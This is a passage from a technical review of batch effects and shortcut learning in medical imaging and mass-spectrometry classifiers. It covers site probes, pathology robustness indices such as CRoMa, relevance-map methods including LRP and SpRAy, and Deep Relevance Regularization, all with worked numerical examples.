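Rahbar then shrank the ABIDE-I scans to 12 × 12 × 12 values and gave them directly to a probe, without a network. On a subset of 331 people, the probe scored 0.95 for site, but only 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age. Coarse properties of the scans were therefore enough to predict the site, and even random layers preserved this information. Untrained networks of two other designs scored 0.92 and 0.99 on average. The deliberately light preprocessing left the skull and uneven brightness in the images, which may have made the site easier to predict. But Souza and colleagues could identify the sites of Parkinson's scans even after matching brightness.

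No clinical or demographic property scored above 0.41 at any depth on ABIDE-I. On ABIDE-II the highest score was 0.55, still below the site score at every depth. Sites also recruit different people, so Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings. The site scores kept at least 95% of their value. Head movement and other unrecorded differences between participants could still contribute to these scores. Using 4.6 times as many voxels barely changed the results.

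The same pattern appeared in functional MRI from the ABIDE participants. A probe on the raw correlations between brain regions scored 0.81 for site and 0.51 for age. After five random layers, the site score was still 0.36, while the age score was practically zero. An untrained network can therefore lose biological information faster than batch information.

Rahbar recommends running any probe on two controls, an untrained copy of the network and the raw input. The untrained copy shows whether pretraining helped, and the raw input shows whether the probe needed a network. The comparison also needs repeated splits of the data. On one split, pretraining appeared to help by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons for sex, age and diagnosis. When the results were averaged over 50 splits, the pretrained network was ahead by that much in only one comparison, and the untrained network was in nine.

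These controls show where the site information comes from, but not whether a classifier relies on it or whether removing it would help, so Rahbar also removed it in two ways. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear probe to predict the site, deletes the directions in the embedding that the probe uses, and repeats. ComBat, a widely used harmonisation method, adjusts the mean and spread of each feature at each site. Projection lowered the site score at the last layer from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to zero.

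Removing site effects did not harm classification or clearly improve it. Balanced accuracy for sex at held-out sites was 0.580 without removal, 0.626 with projection and 0.616 with ComBat, and neither gain was statistically significant. For autism diagnosis, which was linked to site, ComBat did better than projection because it preserves differences related to the diagnosis while adjusting for site.

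Removing site information could severely damage segmentation, in which a network outlines brain structures. Rahbar measured the overlap between predicted and reference outlines at held-out sites, where 1 is a perfect match. Deleting the site directions at the last layer alone changed nothing, but deleting them at all five depths cut the average overlap from 0.84 to 0.18, and the overlap for the hippocampus from 0.83 to almost zero. Deleting the same number of random directions left the average at 0.83, so the directions that identify the site must also carry information about anatomy. The network had reached 0.84 at new sites before any directions were deleted, so the site information had done little harm.

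### Comparing biology with batch in an embedding

Both the biology and the batch can usually be decoded, so it is more useful to ask which has the stronger influence on an embedding. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed the Robustness Index to measure this. For each image patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings, then added up over all patches:

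Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 was among the lowest, at 0.74.

de Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that labels each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. When the vote was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, one in five would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. This is better evidence of harm than a probe score, because it connects the centre to actual mistakes.

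One weakness of the ratio is that a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre counts in both the numerator and the denominator. An embedding in which all 50 neighbours match on both would score exactly 1, whichever influence was stronger. PathoROB, a later benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 centres, therefore counts only two kinds of neighbour. A cross-centre match has the same biology but comes from another centre, and a same-centre distractor has different biology but comes from the same centre:

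Robustness Index = matches / (matches + distractors)

This version runs from 0 to 1. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, all 20 encoders tested showed weaknesses, and the source hospital could be predicted from their embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data.

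Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, identify three flaws in the PathoROB version. It ignores how far away the neighbours are. It gives one score for the whole dataset, so it can't show which patches are vulnerable. It also leaves out any patch that has no match or distractor among its nearest neighbours. On Camelyon, a set of tumour and normal lymph node patches from two hospitals, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the encoder. A patch's nearest neighbours usually shared both its biology and its hospital, and the first match or distractor typically ranked about 149th. The encoders' scores were therefore based on different patches.

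Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every patch a score. It uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a tumour patch from hospital A, the calculation works as follows:

1. Exclude other patches from the same slide.
2. Find the five nearest tumour patches from hospital B. If their distances are 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, the mean distance to the matches is 0.24.
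3. Find the five nearest normal patches from hospital A. If their distances are 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20, the mean distance to the distractors is 0.16.
4. Divide the difference between the means by their sum:

CRoMa = (0.16 − 0.24) / (0.16 + 0.24) = −0.20

The negative margin means that normal tissue from the same hospital looks more similar to this tumour than tumours from the other hospital do. If the two means were swapped, the margin would be +0.20 and the distractors would be 1.5 times as far away as the matches. Dividing by the sum keeps the margin the same if all distances are scaled up equally.

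### Twenty pathology encoders

Grisi and colleagues applied CRoMa to 20 pathology encoders, using 20,400 Camelyon patches divided equally among the four combinations of hospital and tissue type. Probes that take a vote among nearest neighbours distinguished tumour from normal tissue with balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 and identified the hospital with balanced accuracies of 0.91 to 1.00. Every encoder therefore carried both kinds of information.

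The encoders differed in whether biology or the hospital had more influence. The median margin was positive for 13 encoders and negative for seven, and ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. The share of patches with a margin of zero or below, where the hospital mattered at least as much as the biology, ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest median, but 12.9% of patches for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH were still vulnerable, with margins of zero or below. For every encoder, the lowest tenth of margins averaged below zero.

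To test whether these margins predict harm, the researchers trained linear classifiers on each encoder's embeddings. They increased the link between hospital and tissue type in the training data from none to complete, while keeping the training set size and the totals for each hospital and tissue type fixed. The main test data were balanced and came from the same hospitals as the training data. The researchers divided the loss of accuracy by the above-chance accuracy before the shortcut appeared. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is therefore a total loss and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 is a 35% loss, although both are about the same percentage drop in raw accuracy.

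Encoders with higher median margins lost less. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of two other PathoROB datasets. In tests on centres that contributed no training data, it fell to 0.64 on Camelyon and to 0.85 and 0.77 on the others. A weaker correlation is expected there because such tests also measure how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar slides.

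For ranking encoders, CRoMa has little advantage over simpler measures. PathoROB's Robustness Index predicted the losses about as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. On Camelyon, even the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour probe for the hospital ranked the encoders in almost the reverse order of CRoMa (correlation −0.94). This is compatible with the finding that decodable information can be harmless, because a nearest-neighbour probe works well only when the hospital strongly affects the distances between patches, whereas a linear probe can succeed by using one minor direction that a disease classifier ignores.

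CRoMa's main benefit is that it identifies individual patches at risk, although Grisi and colleagues have not yet shown that this helps diagnose the failures of a single model. A better score also does not guarantee a better classifier. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the average Robustness Index of every encoder tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, but the effect on diagnosis must be tested separately. All these measures depend on batch labels, so they cannot detect an artefact from a technical condition that nobody recorded.

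## Relevance maps and what they reveal about artefacts

A relevance map requires only a trained network and an input, not batch labels, so it might expose an artefact that nobody recorded. Someone still has to examine the high-scoring parts of the input and judge whether they could reflect the disease.

### How to compute a map

A tiny network shows how the main methods differ. It has two inputs from a mass spectrum: x₁ is the height of a tumour peak and x₂ is the height of the background next to it. Its three hidden units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

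h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

logit = 3h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃

For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are 4, 3 and 0, and the logit for breast cancer is 12 − 3 + 0 = 9.

The simplest map is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used for images. It measures how much the logit changes per unit of each input. For this spectrum and similar ones, h₃ is off, so the logit is 3(x₁ + 2x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 7x₂, and the gradient is 1 for the peak and 7 for the background. The gradient can mislead with spectra because, as Etmann and colleagues point out, a fixed number of extra ions is a large relative change for a rare ion and a tiny one for an abundant ion.

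Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the peak and 1 × 7 = 7 for the background. The logit is a better starting point than the probability p. With two classes, the gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the map fades as the network becomes more confident.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the logit itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed passing it back one layer at a time under a conservation rule: the relevance scores in every layer must add up to the logit. In the basic version, each unit j divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

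Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight into unit j. In the tiny network, h₁ contributed 12 to the logit and h₂ contributed −3, so these are their relevance scores. The next step back gives:

| Hidden unit | Its relevance | Passed to the peak | Passed to the background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 12 | 12 × 2/4 = 6 | 12 × 2/4 = 6 |
| h₂ | −3 | −3 × 4/3 = −4 | −3 × (−1)/3 = 1 |
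| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Because h₂ counts against breast cancer and the background lowers h₂, the background gets a positive share from h₂. This classification depends mostly on the background, which would be a warning sign in a real spectrum.

Many different maps satisfy conservation, since many pairs of numbers add up to 9. A common variant passes relevance back only through positive contributions. All 9 units then go to h₁, which splits them equally, so the peak and the background get 4.5 each and the warning sign is weaker. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore recommends justifying the choice of rule for each layer. Mixing rules is common. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses one rule for the final layer and another for the layers before it.

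*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which detects the same features at every position and so keeps a rough layout of the image. It averages the gradient of the class logit with respect to each feature over all positions, weights the feature's activations by that average, adds up the weighted activations at each position and sets negative sums to zero. For example, if one feature has activations of 4, 0 and 0 at three positions and an average gradient of 0.5, and another has activations of 0, 2 and 6 and an average gradient of −0.5, the sums are 2, −1 and −3, so the map is 2, 0 and 0. The map is coarse, since a layer that divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid gives cells of 32 × 32 pixels. It also omits evidence against the class, because negative sums become zero.

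### When LRP equals input times gradient

The basic LRP rule and input times gradient both gave 2 and 7. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed why. If vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the logit, the unit's relevance is hⱼvⱼ. An active ReLU has hⱼ = zⱼ, where zⱼ is the sum of its inputs' contributions, so the two cancel:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × hⱼvⱼ = xᵢ × Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ (over active units)

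The last sum is the gradient. The same cancellation works through any number of layers, so a single gradient calculation produces the LRP map for ReLU networks such as those in the tumour study.

The equality does not hold for other nonlinear units. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that LRP replaces the slope of each unit with the ratio of its output to its input. The two are the same for a ReLU but can differ greatly for a sigmoid, which outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP maps of such networks concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful.

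Bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its units, also matter. Adding a bias of 2 to h₁ raises it to 6 and the logit to 18 − 3 = 15. The gradient stays the same, so input times gradient still gives 2 and 7, which leaves 6 of the 15 unexplained. LRP gives the same map if its denominator includes the bias as another input, which then receives the missing 6. If the denominator leaves the bias out, h₁ passes 9 to each input, and the map becomes 5 for the peak and 10 for the background. These scores add up to 15, but 6 of that comes from the bias, which is the same for every spectrum.

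People often add a small number, ε, to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. With ε = 1, a unit whose inputs sum to 4 passes on 80% of its relevance, but one whose inputs sum to 0.1 passes on only 9%. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents this as an advantage, because maps without ε are noisy in deep networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) favours input times gradient because the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary and can add noise or dampen the map.

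Input times gradient always gives zero relevance to an input of zero, so a missing peak never shows up on the map, even if its absence decided the classification. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference, which for spectra could be an average spectrum. They tested it on a network trained to detect whether a stretch of DNA contained both of two short patterns. In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while input times gradient missed one.

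### What artefacts look like

Peaks in a mass spectrum are narrow, so a network that relies on a particular molecule should produce a relevance map with isolated peaks. A baseline difference affects long stretches of the spectrum and should produce broad intervals of relevance, as it seems to have done in the tumour study. Isolated peaks do not prove that the network relies on biology, though, because an ion from the chemical matrix also makes a narrow peak. A calibration error would probably show up around the edges of real peaks, where it is hard to distinguish from biology.

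In images, the clearest sign of an artefact is relevance outside the object. The photoacoustic maps highlighted pixels above the skin. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied an older type of image classifier that recognised horses accurately. Its LRP maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The maps of a neural network trained for the same task highlighted the horse and rider. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

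### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a few reassuring maps do not show that a classifier is free of shortcuts. If a classifier uses an artefact in 2% of images, someone who inspects 20 random maps has a 67% chance of seeing none of them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset:

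1. Compute an LRP map for every sample in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Build a network of maps in which similar maps have strong links, and look for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links to estimate the number of groups. Four completely separate groups would give exactly four eigenvalues of zero, so a large jump after the fourth suggests four groups.
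5. Inspect examples from each group.

SpRAy found four groups of relevance maps for the horse classifier. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software adds at the borders to make images square. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes.

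People can also rank classes by the size of the jump in the eigenvalues and inspect the most suspicious ones first. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to large datasets by plotting the coordinates that the grouping step computes for each map in two dimensions, where people can look for groups by eye. However, SpRAy depends on differences between samples, so if a network uses the same artefact in the same way for every sample in a class, the maps form one group and nothing stands out. With spectra from several laboratories, it would make sense to check whether the groups match the laboratories.

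### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's classification

Preprocessing can create a shortcut. Before training a network on brain MRI, researchers often use software to remove the skull and other tissue around the brain. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects networks that detect Alzheimer's disease. They used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people from a public collection, with the groups matched by age and sex. All the scans had the same magnet strength and slice thickness, and each person's scans were kept in the same part of the data split.

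The team wanted to know whether networks use the texture of the brain, meaning the contrast between grey and white matter, or only its shape. To remove texture, they turned every point brighter than a threshold white and every other point black. They set the threshold at 13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. With the original brightness as a fourth option, and with or without the skull, this gave eight versions of the data. They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each, with ten data splits and three sets of starting weights. The average accuracies were:

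| Brightness | With skull | Skull-stripped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, and removing all texture from the stripped scans lowered it by at most 3.5 points. Accuracy typically varied by four or five points between runs. The researchers ran 600 statistical comparisons between the original stripped scans and the other seven versions, and 120 showed a significant difference. Only 13 of these involved the stripped scans without texture.

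The LRP maps placed most of the relevance at the boundary of the brain tissue. Removing texture from the skull-stripped scans changed the maps less than leaving the skull in. Maps from the scans without texture had an average correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with maps from the original skull-stripped scans, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for maps from scans with the skull.

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on brain volume and on features that skull-stripping had introduced. The skull-stripping program sets everything outside its estimate of the brain to zero, which creates a sharp artificial edge. If it places this edge differently around shrunken brains, the edge can help to predict the disease, but another hospital's program may place it elsewhere. Balancing the batches would not remove this shortcut, because it arises from differences in how one program processes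 scans of patients and healthy people.

The results do not show how much of the accuracy came from the artificial edge. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline also contains genuine signal. At the highest threshold, the network reached 78.0% on scans with the skull, without help from the stripping program, which suggests that much of the useful shape information was real. The experiment also shows that texture is unnecessary, but a network trained on the original scans may still use it, since the correlations were only just over 0.5.

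### What maps can miss or get wrong

Like all relevance maps, the Alzheimer's maps show where the relevant values are, but not which property of those values matters. Relevance at the edge of the brain could come from shrinkage or from the program's cut. Relevance at a spectral peak could come from the peak's height, its width or a small shift in its position.

An artefact that affects the whole input may not stand out on a relevance map. Suppose the baseline contributes 0.001 to the logit at each of 10,000 m/z values, and a tumour peak contributes 0.2 at each of ten values. The baseline contributes 10 in total and the peak only 2, but the peak looks 200 times as high on the map. Summing the relevance over long intervals would reveal the baseline, but there is no corresponding interval to sum over for an overall blur or a change in image sharpness.

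A map can also highlight an input that has no link to the label. Suppose the height of a peak is x₁ = s + b, where s is the tumour signal and b is the baseline, and the background next to it is x₂ = b. If the baseline is unrelated to tumour type, the background alone cannot predict the type. But the best classifier subtracts the background to remove the artefact, computing x₁ − x₂ = s. With s = 1 and b = 3, input times gradient gives 4 for the peak and −3 for the background. The background looks important because the classifier uses it to correct for the baseline, and forcing the classifier to ignore it would make the predictions worse. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, and Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues have studied how such variables make explanation methods misleading.

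In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps reveal a shortcut that the user does not suspect. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class. To check whether a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed a network as a shortcut network if it switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

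The team compared maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag on hand X-rays that contained it, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

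On X-rays without the tag, maps from shortcut and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps from those three did differ, but a user with only one network has no normal network to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For shortcut networks, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a gradient-based map, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible artefacts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when participants had both a warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests the network's response to concepts the user names in advance, such as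 stripes. The experiments covered only images and did not include LRP, so the figures may not apply to spectra.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the artefact is unknown. It rates explanation methods by comparing their output for networks with and without a shortcut. A good rating would show that the explanations contain useful information, but someone inspecting a single network would still have to recognise it.

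### Changing the input to test a map

Changing the highlighted part of the input can test whether the classifier depends on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the older classifier's decisions and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Changing the padding strongly affected the neural network's output for aeroplanes.

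With spectra, one could replace a highlighted interval with the same interval from another laboratory's spectra of the same tumour type, then do the same with an equally long interval that the map did not highlight. The length of the interval matters, because replacing one m/z value at a time would hardly affect a classifier that relies on a baseline spread over thousands of values. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of images with grey squares and found that the results depended heavily on the size of the squares.

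Relevance maps can also guide changes to the network. Le and colleagues studied a skin cancer dataset in which coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They made a Grad-CAM map for each unit in the last layer before the classifier and measured how much of each map overlapped the patch. Disconnecting the units with an overlap above 70% raised accuracy only slightly, from 37% to 40%, on malignant images with an added patch. Many of the remaining units responded to the patch in some images and to the skin lesion in others, so removing them would also have removed some of the signal.

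## Penalising relevance maps that are not sparse

A relevance map depends on the network's parameters, so a designer can add a penalty on the map to the training loss. Deep Relevance Regularization (DRR) penalises maps that are not sparse, that is, those with many entries far from zero. It requires neither batch labels nor annotations of where the artefact lies.

### IsotopeNet

DRR grew out of a problem with IsotopeNet, a network that Behrmann, Etmann and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Learning for Tumor Classification in Imaging Mass Spectrometry*. IsotopeNet slides small filters along the spectrum and condenses about 27,300 intensities into 1,820 values. Each value covers roughly one isotope pattern, the cluster of neighbouring peaks that a peptide (a protein fragment) produces because some of its atoms are heavier than usual. The next layer has separate weights for each position,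 so the network can treat peptides differently. IsotopeNet has 13,935 parameters, compared with 2.1 million for the image-style network tested in the same paper.

IsotopeNet distinguished two types of lung cancer with a balanced accuracy of 84.5%, while a linear classifier on selected peaks reached 78.7% at best. The sensitivity map, a gradient scaled by how much each intensity usually varies, had high peaks at m/z 1406.6 and 1410.7. Earlier work had traced these peaks to cytokeratin-7 and cytokeratin-5, two proteins that pathologists already use as markers.

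On a second task, lung against pancreatic tumours, IsotopeNet did even better, with 96.2% against 84.0% for the linear classifier. But its relevance map oscillated strongly across almost the whole range from m/z 2100 to 2900, although only a few peptides should distinguish the two tumours. The lung and pancreas samples were on separate tissue blocks, so Behrmann and colleagues suspected that the network was using differences between measurements, which might also explain the higher accuracy. Among other remedies, they suggested making the network rely on fewer peaks.

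### The penalty

Etmann and colleagues turned this suggestion into DRR. They assume that only a small part of each spectrum matters for the tumour type. For every training spectrum, they compute the LRP map ρ of the correct class's logit, which for IsotopeNet equals input times gradient. They then minimise the average over the training set of

loss + λ₁ × Σ|ρᵢ| + λ₂ × Σρᵢ²

The sum of absolute values is the 1-norm of the map, and the sum of squares is its squared 2-norm. The number of non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but it changes only in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it. It would also count a tiny entry the same as a huge one. The usual substitute is the 1-norm, best known from the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

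When several inputs are strongly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. Mass spectra contain many such groups, because a peak spans several bins (the narrow intervals that divide the m/z axis), a peptide produces several isotope peaks, and a protein breaks into several peptides. The squared term counteracts this tendency. Suppose a peak has five bins that rise and fall together, and their relevance must total 5. The 1-norm is 5 whether all the relevance is on one bin or each bin has 1, but the squared 2-norm is 25 when it is all on one bin and only 5 when it is spread evenly. The squared term therefore favours using the whole peak, which also makes the map easier to match to a molecule.

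The map must come from the logit rather than the probability, because a map of the probability fades as the network becomes more confident. A penalty on that map would fall mainly on spectra that are difficult to classify. Etmann and colleagues argue that it should fall mainly on spectra the network already classifies well, because the network can tolerate restrictions on these but needs flexibility on the others. A penalty on the logit's map at least does not fade as confidence grows.

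### Why sparse weights are not enough

A penalty on the weights would be simpler, but it would not work in a convolutional network. In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit has a weight for every input, so zero weights can cut out an m/z value completely. A convolutional filter with a 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere is very sparse, but it copies the whole spectrum to the next layer. IsotopeNet also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the spectrum passes through even if all the weights in that layer are zero.

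A zero weight in the first layer also removes an m/z value for every spectrum, whereas DRR lets a peak matter for some spectra and not others. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and Abraham, 2019) likewise selects one set of features for the whole dataset, and a feature can enter the hidden layers only if its direct connection to the output is active. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) selects features separately for each sample, using learned gates instead of a penalty on the map.

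### The second backward pass

In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the logits and a backward pass computes how the loss changes with each parameter. DRR already needs a backward pass to compute the map, because the map contains the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. Training then also requires computing how the map changes with each parameter, which means differentiating through that backward pass.

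*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats training with a gradient penalty as ordinary training of a network twice as deep, in which the original backward pass follows the original forward pass. Most of the computing time goes into matrix multiplications and convolutions. For a ReLU network with L layers and a penalty on the gradient of a logit, each training step takes 4L − 1 of these operations instead of 2L − 1, or about twice as many.

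Etmann also proves that the penalty has no gradient with respect to the biases of such a network. The tiny network from the previous section shows why. When the peak is 2 and the background is 1, its third hidden unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁), is off and the map is (2, 7). Adding a bias to that unit doesn't change the map until the bias passes 1. Then the unit switches on, the map jumps to (−2, 9), and its 1-norm rises from 9 to 11. On either side of the jump, the penalty does not depend on the bias, so its gradient there is zero. Etmann argues that such jumps, which could make training unstable, cause little trouble in practice because training averages the penalty over many examples and the jumps occur at different parameter values for each.

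### A baseline against a peak

An invented example with a linear model shows what the penalty favours. Suppose the baseline across 100 bins is 1.0 in class A and 1.1 in class B, and a single peak has height 0 in class A and 1 in class B. Either difference can separate the classes. The model must score class B higher than class A by m.

If it uses the baseline, the intensities differ by 0.1 in each of 100 bins, or 10 in total, so each bin needs a weight of m/10. The relevance of each bin is then 0.1m in class A and 0.11m in class B. If the model uses the peak, the weight is m and the relevance is 0 in class A and m in class B. For one spectrum from each class, the penalties are:

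| | Using the baseline | Using the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-norm, class A | 10m | 0 |
| 1-norm, class B | 11m | m |
| **1-norm, sum** | **21m** | **m** |
| Squared 2-norm, class A | m² | 0 |
| Squared 2-norm, class B | 1.21m² | m² |
| **Squared 2-norm, sum** | **2.21m²** | **m²** |

Both terms favour the peak, but the 1-norm does not do so because the peak is narrow. If the step from 1.0 to 1.1 occurred in one bin only, that bin would need a weight of 10m, and the 1-norms would still add up to 21m. The number of bins cancels out. For intensities a and b in the two classes, the sum is

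m × (a + b) / (b − a)

Penalising the 1-norm thus favours features whose contrast between classes is large relative to their intensity. Using the baseline incurs a large penalty because most of its intensity is the same in both classes but still adds to the map. In a linear model, the average 1-norm of the maps is a lasso penalty in which each weight is scaled by the average intensity of its bin.

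The squared term penalises wide features less. Spreading the baseline difference over n bins gives a squared 2-norm of 221m²/n, which is smaller than the peak's m² once n exceeds 221, and a baseline can easily be that wide. When λ₁ = λ₂, however, the 1-norm usually determines which feature has the lower total penalty. At 10,000 bins, the baseline's total is lower only when m exceeds about 20, far more than a confident classification requires.

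DRR gives no extra penalty to an artefact that is itself an isolated peak. It penalises a matrix ion with height 0 in one class and 1 in the other exactly as much as a tumour protein with the same heights. It also penalises a tumour protein that raises a high background by only 10% as much as the baseline artefact, so it can discard real biological signals when their contrast is low.

Baseline correction can also weaken the penalty. Suppose software subtracts 1.0 from every bin, leaving a residual baseline of 0 in class A and 0.1 in class B. The penalty for using the baseline difference is now m in the 1-norm, the same as for using the peak, and only m²/n in the squared 2-norm. DRR would no longer discourage the model from using the artefact. Etmann and colleagues corrected the baseline before training, so how much their penalty discouraged the use of baseline differences depends on how much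 intensity the correction left in both classes.

DRR can also miss peaks in networks with two logits, because it penalises only the relevance map of the correct class. Suppose a peak appears only in breast spectra and lowers the ovarian logit. In ovarian spectra, the peak has zero height and so zero relevance. In breast spectra, the penalty applies only to the breast logit's map. The network can therefore use the peak without penalty, whether it comes from the tumour or the instrument.

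### The test in Bremen and Trier

Etmann and colleagues tested DRR on the spectra of 99 breast and 84 ovarian cancer patients from the two laboratories. Both laboratories used the same model of mass spectrometer and the same calibration standard. A pathologist marked the tumour regions separately for each laboratory's measurements. After baseline correction, the researchers kept the range from m/z 800 to 2000 and divided each spectrum by its total ion count.

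They divided the patients at random into five groups. They trained each network on one laboratory's spectra from four groups, then used it to classify the other laboratory's spectra from the fifth. Repeating this for every group, and with the laboratories swapped, took ten networks.

The researchers chose the penalty weight by nested cross-validation, running a second cross-validation inside each training set. They split the training patients into five groups again and tried seven values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², using only the training laboratory's spectra. They set λ₁ and λ₂ to the same value λ to keep the search small. The search still required 350 networks, which together with the ten final ones took about 25 days of computing on one graphics card.

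Etmann and colleagues expected validation in the training laboratory to favour too weak a penalty, so they took the λ with the best validation score and moved up to the next value on their list, which was about three times as large. This is a rule of thumb, and one step may not be enough. Since they tested only the ten final networks on the other laboratory's spectra, the experiment does not show how much the result depends on this step.

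For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the k m/z values that best separated the classes in the training data, as measured by AUROC. They chose k between 5 and 200 by the same nested procedure, again moving one step towards the simpler model. The balanced accuracies were:

| | Network without penalty | Network with DRR | Linear classifier on selected peaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per spectrum | 37.3% | 77.4% | 75.5% |
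| Per patient (majority vote) | 34.9% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

With DRR, the average relevance maps were also much sparser, consisting mostly of isolated peaks instead of the broad intervals seen without the penalty. The average map for the training spectra resembled the one for the other laboratory's test spectra much more closely. Etmann and colleagues take the accuracy and the maps as signs that the networks had learned relevant information that persists across measurements, though they say that only further tests can establish whether the remaining peaks are biological.

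### How much of the gain is due to DRR

The 40-point gain looks large partly because the ordinary networks scored below chance, which suggests that the artefact they used reversed between the laboratories. An artefact of block preparation would probably have been the same in both laboratories, since both measured the same blocks, so this one more likely arose during measurement. For example, the baseline may have been higher for the breast blocks in Bremen and for the ovarian blocks in Trier.

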